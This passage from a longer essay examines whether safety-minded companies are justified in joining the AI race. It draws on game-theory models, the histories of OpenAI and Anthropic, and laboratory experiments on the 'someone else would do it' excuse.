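Defenders of careful companies can also accept the rule but dispute what it implies. They can argue that the rule is meant to protect people from being killed, so it should forbid people to add to the danger. If a careful builder would lower the total risk, it would not break the rule, and keeping it out would make everyone more likely to die. In the worked example, the builder's presence cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18.5%, before counting the faster race. The case also differs from Jim's, because he has to kill one man to save the others, whereas a lower risk of extinction is better for every person who faces it.

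One reply is that the people at risk never agreed to the risk. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would improve the patient's chances, because the decision is the patient's to make. An AI company that risks everyone's life has asked hardly anyone for consent. The captives in Jim's story understand their situation and beg him to accept the captain's offer, which may be one reason his choice seems easier to defend than George's.

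A defender might say that people would agree if they understood the choice. Doctors reason this way about unconscious patients, and if the only options really were a 20% risk and an 18.5% risk, it would be strange to prefer 20%. But doctors presume consent only when they can't ask. People might also reject both options and insist that their governments stop both companies. The claim that no third option exists usually comes from one of the builders.

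A company can partly answer this objection by publishing its estimates of the risk, supporting laws that would let governments stop it along with its rivals, and obeying if they do. These steps would give the public more say than it has now, but they would fall well short of consent. One country's voters might accept the risk on behalf of people in other countries, who would also die if the builders were wrong and who had no vote.

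## The case that the argument creates the race it cites

In Williams's story, George's zealous colleague would research nerve gas even if George had never existed. AI companies, by contrast, build partly in response to what they see one another doing. A company that builds because its rivals are hurrying may itself be the reason they are hurrying, in which case it is helping to cause the danger it uses to justify its work.

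### Each company thinks it is the careful one

Vitalik Buterin bases his reply to Scott Alexander on Alexander's own 2010s essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*. In it, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it is "stronger in the hands of the good guys". Violence and rhetoric are symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anybody, so people who fight with them can win only by coincidence.

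Buterin thinks Plan C, in which the careful companies race ahead and then pause to make their AI safe, betrays this ideal. A careless company can buy chips and hire engineers as easily as a careful one, and give the same reason for doing so. He grants that the plan makes perfect sense to the people following it, but several groups might follow it at once. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he expects they would then race one another. Each would see faster work or weaker safeguards elsewhere as a threat, while all of them claimed to be protecting the public. The pressure to keep a lead would also encourage each group to keep secrets and trust fewer people.

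His moral rule comes from the Golden Rule and Kant: treat other people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Glover had rejected this sort of test, arguing that a full description of an act includes what other people will actually do. Glover's objection has less force here because AI companies are all doing the same thing.

Buterin doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. He thinks many conflicts are between two sides that both believe in something good and have made sacrifices for it, unlike the evil children learn about, which means putting selfish goals above other people's welfare. Someone who forces his own idea of justice on such an opponent becomes hard to tell apart from someone selfish. Two sincere companies can race just as dangerously as two cynical ones, which matters for Anthropic because its defenders often stress how sincere its founders were.

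The obvious answer is that some builders are more careful than others. The worse-rival argument justifies only a builder whose rival is in fact worse. If one company's AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and another's has a 20% chance, it would be silly to treat the companies alike just because both chief executives say they are the responsible one.

This is true, but each company has to decide for itself whether it is the careful one. "Drive home only if you're sober" is a good rule, but drunk people regularly misapply it, which is why the police carry breath tests. A careful company can avoid this problem if it has evidence that a careless one would struggle to produce, such as a good report from inspectors it doesn't control. That evidence would be an asymmetric weapon in Alexander's sense, but a chief executive's opinion of the competition would not, since any chief executive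 can offer one.

In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he denies that the better side should then surrender. That is reasonable, but Buterin's objection is partly about why they would fail to agree. Plan C depends on companies trusting one another at the most dangerous moment, after years of justifying their work by saying that the others can't be trusted.

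### A game with two companies

People often describe the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players would be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, argues that if the technology is dangerous enough, the race is a Stag Hunt instead. In that game, either of two hunters can catch a rabbit alone, but they must work together to catch a stag, which is worth more to each of them, so each wants to hunt the stag as long as the other does too.

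To illustrate the post's model with invented numbers, suppose two companies each choose whether to build a superintelligent AI or halt. If one company wins the race and its AI is safe, that company gains 10 and the other loses 10. If the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, both lose 90. If both halt, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows a company's average result under three sets of beliefs about the risk.

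| What happens | Both AIs have a 5% risk | Both AIs have a 20% risk | "Ours has a 5% risk, theirs 20%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this company builds | 5 | −10 | 5 |
| Only the rival builds | −14 | −26 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 | −10.5 |

When the risk is 5%, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both companies prefer a joint halt (0) to a race (−4.5), but each does better by building whatever its rival does. If the rival halts, a company gets 5 by building and 0 by halting. If the rival builds, the company gets −4.5 by building and −14 by halting. So both build, and both end up worse off than if both had halted.

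At 20%, a company no longer wants to build alone, because a likely catastrophe outweighs the prize. If both halt, neither has a reason to restart. If both build, neither has a reason to stop. The switch comes at a risk of 10%, because these numbers make a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. In general it comes at

*W* / (*W* + *D*)

where *W* is the gain from winning and *D* is the loss from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk is enough. The post points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates a stable halt may be possible.

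The last column adds the worse-rival argument. The post gives both sides the same risk, but here a company believes that its own AI has a 5% risk and its rival's has 20%. It would still rather halt together than race, but it would also build if the rival halted, because it expects to gain 5. If both companies think this way, both build, though they cannot both be right about whose AI is safer. If the true risk is 20% for each, they end up at −18. They could have had a stable halt if each had also assumed a 20% risk for its own AI.

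Thinking badly of a rival can do damage even when a company sees itself accurately. Suppose both companies put the risk at 20% and would gladly halt together, but each believes that the other puts it at only 5%. Each then expects the other to build regardless, and builds too, because −18 is better than −26. When each sees the other building, as it predicted, it takes this as proof that it was right, even though it was wrong about what the other believed.

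A company may be unsure whether its rival will halt. With a 20% risk on both sides, it should halt if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that the rival will. If it thinks the rival's AI has a 40% risk, that threshold rises to 62%. Halting therefore requires more trust when the rival seems more dangerous, but people usually trust dangerous rivals least.

A commenter on the post makes the good point that the people in charge may not think a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, because a superintelligent AI might let them live far beyond a normal lifespan. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is only twice as bad would want to build alone at any risk below 33%, including 20%.

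Where a halt could be stable, the practical problem is assuring each side that the other will also stop. A RAND model of the race suggests that incentives will favour speed until countries coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side sees the danger, knows that the other sees it, and knows that the other knows this. The two companies that misjudge each other's fears lack this common knowledge. Irving's conditional pause is one way to find out what a rival would do, but he warns that the company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

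Governments can misjudge each other in the same way. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only the US government so far appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, Americans who say they must beat China may be starting the race themselves. But a government can race without announcing it, so China's silence is weak evidence of restraint.

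Freese (2026), in *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, thinks the argument companies use to justify continuing is actually a case for regulation. If a company can't stop because its competitors won't, that is "almost the textbook reason" to make rules that bind all of them. In the 5% column, a law that stopped both companies would leave both better off. So a company that sincerely makes the worse-rival argument should welcome such a law, at least if the law covers the rivals the company is worried about.

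### How extra teams and suspicion raise the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents the best-known model of a race in which teams can gain speed by cutting safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The chance that this AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a team that takes every precaution causes no disaster but may lose the race.

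The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that every team does the best it can given what the others are doing. If nobody knows how capable anyone is, the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or zero where this would be negative. The formulas are longer when teams know more. With *μ* at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, they give these chances of disaster:

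| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every row. More surprisingly, so does letting the teams know everyone's capability, because a leader who knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. AI companies publish test scores with most of their new models, so they are probably closer to the bottom row than the top. Armstrong and his colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, so hiding these scores would have a drawback.

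In the model, adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The best of many teams is then probably good enough to win safely. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

Halving the enmity between two teams that know everything about each other cuts the risk from 42% to 23%. Founders and executives have some influence over that enmity. When they tell recruits that it would be terrible if a competitor got there first, they give their staff a reason to accept more risk to prevent it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing it by building trust, sharing technology and merging teams.

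However, all the teams in this model have the same attitude to safety and differ only in ability and luck. The model therefore can't refute someone who says his company is more conscientious than the others, though it does show how much harm he could do if he were wrong.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, address more directly whether a careful newcomer helps. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes a disaster more likely if any firm succeeds. But "cautious public entry" can improve matters in some environments, as can merging firms or regulating their resources. An extra builder therefore isn't always harmful, though a private company that has to raise money from investors differs from a cautious public newcomer.

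Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic than the LessWrong post. In the Stag Hunt, a worse catastrophe makes a halt easier to keep, but Tan argues that it doesn't deter anyone once a race has begun. In his model, two players compete for a prize that goes almost entirely to whoever deploys first, and a catastrophe ruins both of them whoever causes it. The loss from a catastrophe is therefore the same whether a player deploys or waits, so it cancels out of the decision. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which players deploy although they expect to lose by it, and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

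In the table's 20% column, building alone gives −10 and letting the rival build alone gives −26, a difference of 16. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the results would be −172 and −188, and the difference would still be 16. A player who is sure that someone will deploy should therefore want to be first, however bad the catastrophe.

The disagreement is about what a rival does if a company stops. Tan assumes that the rival carries on, and he says that models with more hopeful results describe the time before a race begins, when players can still choose to cooperate. His assumption is the same as the first premise of the worse-rival argument, that someone will build the technology regardless. Anyone who accepts it will find his conclusion hard to reject, but his model doesn't describe the situation of a company that thinks its rivals might also stop.

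Tan's players race because coming second would ruin them, even if neither thinks the other is careless. Believing that the other is careless makes things worse. In the last column of the table, building alone gives 5 and letting the rival do it gives −26, a difference of 31. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the difference would be more than 150. So if each company is convinced it is the careful one, a greater danger makes both *more* eager to be first. This may partly explain why people who are terrified of AI have founded so many companies to build it.

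Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the whole loss, which is twice what either player suffers. He argues that this would deter companies even though nobody could collect the money after human extinction, because a company can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. The other is to share the prize, so that coming second is no longer a disaster. He doesn't expect smaller accidents to end the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

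### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that people calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people recruited online played a simple version of the race for money, each as a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, which the two shared if they tied.

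A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything, and this risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The highest possible risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Over a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10% version, but only 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. People still chose Unsafe often in all three versions, even though a pair did far better in the two riskier ones if both stayed safe.

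The researchers' main predictions, registered in advance, failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and people who liked gambling in a separate test were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

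The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction. The idea is plausible but still needs an experiment designed to test it.

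Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether competition made people act less safely than they would have alone. Its lessons for companies are even more limited, because the players were strangers in a short game, with no regulators, no reputation to protect and no way to negotiate. Most importantly, an unsafe player risked only their own winnings. Fernández Domingos and Han chose this design to isolate individual incentives, but it means nobody could have chosen Unsafe to protect the world from a reckless opponent. The copying they found looks more like fear of losing. An employee who says he is racing to keep people safe might have the same fear, but the experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

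### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

The history of the leading AI companies fits Buterin's description well. Altman and Musk started OpenAI in 2015 because they didn't want Google to build general AI first, and they meant to make the race safer. By 2024, people who had left OpenAI had started three more companies. Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, intending to take safety more seriously. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

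The original rival, Google DeepMind, was not obviously indifferent to the danger either. Its head, Demis Hassabis, signed the same 2023 statement as Altman and Amodei, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Tan opens his paper with it. Signing a statement is easy, and Google may still have been the less careful builder. But people at each of these companies could say they took the danger seriously, and each new company was a reason for the others to hurry.

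OpenAI added a competitor. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, so the technology would probably have arrived without OpenAI, though perhaps later.

Whether OpenAI also added a safeguard depends on which danger people have in mind. Musk feared that a single company would control the world's most powerful technology. A second company reduces that danger even if it is no more careful than the first. If the main danger is that someone loses control of an AI, a second company creates another way for that to happen. Buterin worries about both dangers, so he doesn't object simply to the number of competitors. By EconoTimes' account, he wants many organisations to have defensive AI tools and doesn't want safety to depend on one organisation's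 promise to control superintelligence kindly.

The case that Anthropic's founding added a safeguard is stronger. Even CA23, who calls Anthropic's strategy racing, thinks the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But its founding also took a group of safety-minded people out of OpenAI. Their leaving may have made OpenAI more like the careless rival they were worried about, unless they had no influence there, in which case they lost little by going and could do more good elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they had influence.

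At first, Anthropic seemed likely to be a mild competitor. Amodei said on a podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build models far bigger than other organisations'. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) compares this with the release of Claude 3 in 2024, which Anthropic said was better than OpenAI's GPT-4, and the more powerful models that followed. Claude 3 didn't strictly break with what Amodei had said, since a better model needn't be much bigger, but it gave OpenAI and Google a stronger competitor to catch, as Zarkesh later complained.

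So both foundings added a competitor, and Anthropic's probably also added a safeguard. The evidence for the added competition is stronger, because anyone can see a company's products, while the case for the safeguard depends on a guess about how rivals would have behaved without Anthropic.

Someone who now thinks Anthropic has become careless could use the same argument to start yet another company. Coxon left the industry instead.

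## Experiments on whether a likely replacement makes people behave worse

Interviews and resignation letters show that technologists talk about their replacements, but not whether the thought of a replacement changes what anyone does, because nobody knows how the same people would have behaved without it. Experiments can test this by offering two similar groups the same reward for the same harm and giving only one group a reason to think the harm will happen whatever they choose. Economists call the no-difference argument the replacement excuse when people use it to justify a selfish act. In most of their experiments, people behave worse when this excuse is available, but the results differ on how much worse and on whether a clear social norm can prevent it.

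### Sharing responsibility for electric shocks

The oldest evidence, a 1975 experiment by Bandura, Underwood and Fromson, is about shared responsibility and didn't involve a replacement. Supervisors punished problem-solvers with stronger (fake) electric shocks when they set the level as a team than when they set it alone. Bandura later described how the supervisors talked about their choices. Those who punished alone, and had heard the problem-solvers described in humane terms, rarely made excuses and consistently rejected harsh punishment. Those who punished as a team, and had heard the problem-solvers described as being like animals, often justified the shocks, especially when they kept raising the level and the problem-solvers' work got worse. Supervisors who made excuses also punished more harshly than those who disapproved of the shocks.

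The excuses may have led to the harsher shocks, or the supervisors may have chosen the shocks first and found the excuses afterwards. A team member also has less influence over the shock level than someone who sets it alone, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feeling less responsible from the effect of being less responsible. Nobody was waiting to take over from a supervisor who refused, so the experiment also doesn't test the effect of believing that someone else would do it.

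### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, came closer to testing that claim. They offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates, €10 to let healthy young mice be gassed, after showing them a video of how the gas works. Of these, 124 each decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each member chose whether to take the €10 without knowing what the others chose, and all eight mice died if anyone took it.

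Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. The difference is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). One person taking the money was enough to kill all of a group's mice, and this happened in every group. Deaths therefore rose from 46% to 100%, while selfish choices rose by about 13 percentage points.

The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories normally gas such mice. Participants learned this only afterwards. The researchers point out that all the mice would have died without the experiment. This defence is much like the worse-rival argument, and it is a good one in this case.

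The experiment depends on whether people think they are pivotal, which means that their choice alone decides the outcome. A member of a group is pivotal only if all seven others refuse the money. Otherwise the mice die anyway, and she has given up €10 for nothing. In the researchers' model, someone who cares only about results should therefore refuse only if

value of the mice to her > €10 / chance that all seven others refuse

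When she decides alone, she is certain to be pivotal, so she should refuse if she values the mouse at more than €10. If each of the other seven has a 54% chance of refusing, the rate among people who decided alone, the chance that all seven refuse is only 1.3%, and she should take the money unless the mice are worth about €750 to her. When some people take the money, the others become less likely to be pivotal and have less reason to refuse, which can lead more of them to take it.

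Participants seem to have reasoned in roughly this way. Falk and colleagues asked group members how likely it was that all the others had refused, and those who thought it more likely took the money less often. The correlation was fairly strong, but it may arise because selfish people expect others to be selfish too. Among those who were certain that someone else would kill the mice, 17.9% still refused the €10, as Glover's Solzhenitsyn principle recommends.

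### Learning that refusal is futile

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 481 people and a different harm. Participants could take €10 or let the researchers give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. A group could earn the charity €120, but only if all eight members refused the €10. In some groups everyone chose at once, and in others they chose in turn and could see earlier choices. Most participants then played an unexpected second round.

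| How people decided | Participants | Took the money, first round | Took the money, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 121 | 39.7% | Less than a point higher |
| In a group, all at once | 120 | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In a group, one after another | 240 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| The first person in each sequence | 30 | 43.3% | 76.7% |

None of the groups that chose all at once earned the donation. Of the 30 groups that chose in turn, only two earned it in each round.

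The figure of 72.1% makes people look worse than they were. Once somebody in the sequence had taken the money, the donation was lost and refusing would have helped no one, and about 95% of the people who came later took the money too. The choices of the people who went first are more informative, because the donation was still intact when they decided. In the first round they behaved much like people deciding alone. Most of those who refused then found out that somebody later in the sequence had taken the money. In the second round, more than three-quarters of the people who went first took it themselves, having learned, correctly by then, that refusing alone achieved nothing.

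Falk and colleagues found no sign that participants exaggerated how selfish the others were, as they might have if the argument were merely an excuse. Participants greatly overestimated the chance that any seven of them would all refuse, which was about 0.2% given how people behaved when they all chose at once. The researchers also paid 87 outsiders, who had no money to gain from the choice itself, to guess the same chance accurately, and their guesses were about the same as the participants'. Perhaps neither group realised how quickly the chance shrinks when seven people all have to refuse. Even so, the participants who took the money because they thought their choice was unlikely to matter were right about that.

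These results therefore support Bandura's theory less than the word "excuse" suggests. The participants may have switched off their self-reproach, or they may have decided, correctly, that they couldn't save the mice or the donation. The groups are also more like Parfit's two gunmen, who fire at the same moment, than like George and the zealous chemist, because the other seven members make their own choices and none of them replaces a member who refuses.

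### Repetition and markets

Markets provide real replacements. If one trader turns down a profitable deal, another can usually take it. Economists' interest in this subject owes a great deal to an experiment that Falk and Szech published in *Science* in 2013, which used the same choice between money and a mouse. It found that 46.0% of people would let a mouse die for €10 when they decided alone. When a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed, 72.2% of the sellers would accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. (The 46.0% comes from 124 people, exactly as in the later experiment with groups of eight, so the two studies apparently share a comparison group and are not fully independent evidence.)

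Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the people who decided alone had chosen once, while the bargainers had played ten rounds. With 666 students in Zurich, they varied bargaining and the number of rounds separately. Participants could take a share of 20 Swiss francs, or leave it and have the researchers donate 60 francs, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table shows how many participants would give up the operation for 10 francs or less.

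| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No bargaining | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining with a partner | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table reproduces the famous result almost exactly. But bargaining made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same, so repetition explains the gap.

Part of the effect of repetition comes from how both studies measured selfishness. They classified each person by the lowest price accepted in any round, so ten rounds gave ten chances to lapse. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's middle price instead, the share classified as selfish was about 57% both with and without bargaining, still clearly higher than in a single round. They suggest that people may treat a generous choice in one round as a licence for a selfish one in another. On average, behaviour did not get steadily worse over the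 ten rounds. This does not support Bandura's idea that people disengage gradually, although a 90-minute session is a poor test of something he thought could happen over many years.

This criticism doesn't refute the replacement excuse. When only two people bargained, either could save the operation by refusing to agree, so neither could say that someone else would have made the deal. But the criticism does mean that anyone comparing a market with individual choices has to let people repeat both.

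### Markets where someone can always step in

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman took that precaution and also used real replacements. Their laboratory markets each had five buyers and five sellers, who knew that every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Of 1,022 participants, 841 rated it socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of giving UNICEF €1.50.

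The main comparison was between three kinds of market:

- In the first, each person could trade only one unit. A seller who stayed out therefore reduced the number of units that the market could trade, and nobody could make up for her absence.
- The second was a larger version of the first. Each person could trade three units, but someone who stayed out still reduced the total.
- In the third, any trader could supply or buy everything the market could trade. If one person refused a deal, somebody else could always make it.

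The researchers arranged the prices so that the last few trades brought the traders very little profit but still cost UNICEF a full donation. In the first market, 16% of the participants tried to make such trades, as did 32% in the second and 83% in the third. The total amount traded in the third market was statistically indistinguishable from what completely selfish people would have traded.

One possible explanation is that, in a market without limits, a few unscrupulous traders do most of the business while everyone else stays out, which Ziegler and colleagues call market selection. Another is that ordinary traders join in because they expect to be replaced. The 83% participation rate already counts against the first explanation. The researchers also filled some markets with people whose earlier choices had put them near the middle of the moral range, and told them so. Traders in these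 markets behaved just as badly.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested the second explanation directly. Participants thought they were more likely to be replaced in the third kind of market than in the second, and those who thought so traded more. The researchers then gave some participants selected information from earlier sessions, which led them to believe that more of the others were trading, and they traded more as a result. This is better evidence than the correlation in the mouse experiment because the researchers changed what participants believed, so the result can't be explained by selfish people assuming that everyone else is selfish.

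After trading, participants rated the trades as about equally inappropriate in all three markets. The chance of being replaced had greatly affected their behavior but hardly affected their moral judgments. Bandura's theory predicts this pattern, since moral disengagement leaves people's standards unchanged. A kinder interpretation is that participants may have thought this kind of act was generally wrong, but also that refusing to do it here would save no vaccines.

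Someone can believe that he was replaceable and still reject that as an excuse. Andrew Fastow, who helped hide huge losses as chief financial officer of the energy company Enron, later said that if he had refused, the company would have "just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it" (quoted by Falk and colleagues).

A 2022 draft of the market study includes a finding relevant to how AI companies judge one another. Before the markets opened, each participant chose privately between money and donations. Afterwards, Ziegler and colleagues asked everyone to guess how the typical participant had made these choices. People who had been in markets with many units were much too pessimistic. They had seen almost everybody trade and seem to have inferred that the others cared little about vaccines. But many of the others probably traded because they too expected to be replaced.

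Two AI companies that would both gladly stop may misjudge each other in this way, because each can see the other's models but not its reluctance to build them.

### Whether a social norm can stop it

The traders in Amsterdam made trades that they knew a norm condemned, which an earlier study had suggested people wouldn't do. In the working paper *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) tested whether people justify a selfish act by saying that someone else will do it if they don't. They reported that participants did not use this excuse when a social norm classed the act as immoral. When there was no such norm, participants were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could otherwise do so.

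The published article, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023), is much more cautious. It reports a series of experiments and describes the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit how much the excuse affects behaviour. According to the first version, the norm stopped people from using the excuse, but the published article allows that it may only weaken the excuse's effect. Other explanations also remain open, as they always do when researchers compare an act that people condemn with one that they tolerate, because the two acts may differ in other ways.

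Caution seems right, because in several of these experiments many people broke a norm they recognised. In Zurich, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir asked 62 other students how most people would judge someone who took 20 francs instead of having the researchers pay for a leprosy operation. All but one said most people would disapprove. Yet about 41% of the participants were willing to give up the operation for 10 francs or less in a single round, even though they had no replacement to blame.

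A norm may hold back the replacement excuse in one laboratory but not in another because its effect depends on what people see others doing. In Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman's markets, participants watched one another break the norm every few seconds, which may have persuaded them that nobody took it seriously. The chance of being replaced was also about as high as it could be. Norms may also work better when people can enforce them. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment with a large sample of non-students in which traders preferred to decide after learning whether others had entered the market, and people often used the opportunity to punish immoral trading. These explanations remain guesses because none of these studies varied both the strength of the norm and the chance of replacement in the same market.

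If Bartling and Özdemir are even partly right, the excuse should work well in AI companies, because most people there don't regard building a more capable model as shameful, and an engineer who does it well can expect praise. Mowshowitz's blunt rule against such work is partly an attempt to create a norm against it. The experiments also give some support to Glover's view that it matters how respectable the work seems, but they suggest that disapproval may achieve little while everyone can see the work continuing.

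### Two opposite excuses

In the experiments so far, people had a real reason to think that their choice might not matter. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) instead studied what happens when people only read an excuse. They registered their plan in advance, surveyed a representative sample of Germans in January and February 2025, and analysed 2,369 responses. The results come from a preliminary draft.

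Participants made three choices, each between a cheaper product and a more expensive one with lower carbon emissions. They could fly from Munich to Paris for €85 or take the train for €110, choose apples from New Zealand or Germany, and buy an ordinary or an organic cotton T-shirt. The products were imaginary, but for one in five participants, the researchers gave one of the three choices real consequences. If it was the travel choice, a participant who had picked the flight received the €25 price difference. For a participant who had picked the train, the researchers instead paid a charity to cut emissions by 156 kilograms, the difference between the two journeys.

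The participants were in four groups. The first read only the prices and emissions. The second also read neutral facts, such as that both the flight and the train would run and still had tickets. The third read those facts and a replacement excuse, that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. The fourth read the facts and what Danzer and Holzmann call a waste excuse, that if they didn't take the flight, the seat might stay empty.

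| Effect on the share choosing the cheaper option | Flight | T-shirt | New Zealand apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement excuse | +5.5 points | +5.4 points (weak evidence) | No significant effect |
| Waste excuse | +12.1 points | +11.5 points | +7.9 points |

The neutral facts alone had no significant effect on these choices.

Participants were more willing to fly when given the excuse that somebody else would take the seat, and also when given the contradictory excuse that nobody would. Both excuses included the claim that the flight would take place anyway, and a person might reasonably think that one passenger more or less hardly changes its emissions. But neither excuse applied to the real consequences of the choice, because if a participant picked the train, the charity received its money whether or not an imaginary stranger took the seat on the plane. Participants may have answered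 as if they were really booking a journey. If they didn't, this is the best evidence in any of these studies that people use the replacement excuse even when it isn't a good reason.

The excuses also changed what people believed about others. Participants who read the replacement excuse estimated the share of other people choosing the flight to be 3.7 percentage points higher than did those who read only the prices and emissions. The waste excuse raised the estimate by 6.0 points, although Danzer and Holzmann had expected a decrease because the excuse suggests that others are staying off the plane. They suggest that participants may have adjusted their beliefs about others to make their own choice more acceptable. Critics suspect people at AI companies of doing the same with their beliefs about rivals.

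Participants overestimated other people's selfishness. They guessed on average, across all four groups, that 53% would choose the flight, but 35% did. For the New Zealand apples, they guessed 48%, and the true figure was 25%.

The evidence about norms is mixed. The replacement excuse made the apples and the ordinary T-shirt seem more socially acceptable, but not the flight, where it had its clearest effect on choices. The neutral facts also made some of the cheaper options seem more acceptable, and the neutral facts and the replacement excuse each raised estimates of how many others would buy the ordinary T-shirt by 2.4 points. The groups also differed somewhat by chance. For example, 44% of the people who read only prices and emissions had finished the most academic kind of schooling, compared with 35% of those who read the replacement excuse. Danzer and Holzmann adjusted for this, but effects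 of about five points are small enough for such differences to matter.

Ziegler and colleagues report that in a 2014 study by Falk and Szech, almost a third of participants paid to make it less clear that their own choice decided a morally questionable outcome. People who wanted to feel less responsible would have a reason to pay for this uncertainty, while people who cared only about results would have no obvious one. However, Ziegler and colleagues also cite a 2020 voting experiment that found only mixed evidence that people behave differently when their vote is less likely to decide the result.

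### A replacement who would do more harm

All these experiments test the no-difference argument. The other people in them would do the same harm as the participant, so none tests the worse-rival argument that AI companies rely on. Falk and colleagues mention that argument only in passing. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would sell them with "nothing like the same compunctions". Falk and colleagues call this a refined version of the replacement argument, and add that such claims may often be mere excuses. They don't test whether people find it more persuasive than the ordinary version. People probably would, because it lets them believe they are doing good.

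The small stakes also make it hard to apply the results to AI. Participants gave up about €10 to protect a mouse or a modest donation, so a low chance of changing the outcome was enough to make refusing seem pointless. When the harm is enormous, even a tiny chance of preventing it can justify refusing. Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year and thinks her refusal has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. She should refuse if preventing it is worth more than $1 trillion to her, or about $125 for each of the eight billion people alive. By this standard, "it would probably happen anyway" is a weak defence for someone who takes extinction seriously, and she needs the stronger claim that her refusal would make things worse.

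Most of the laboratory participants were students or other volunteers who, like the online players in the AI race experiment, decided anonymously among strangers. The groups of eight had no way to agree to save their mice or to promise publicly to refuse. Colleagues at an AI company can talk to one another and threaten to leave together. But they have far more money at stake, and they may spend years in a workplace where everyone around them accepts the argument. It isn't obvious whether they would resist the excuse more or less often than students do.

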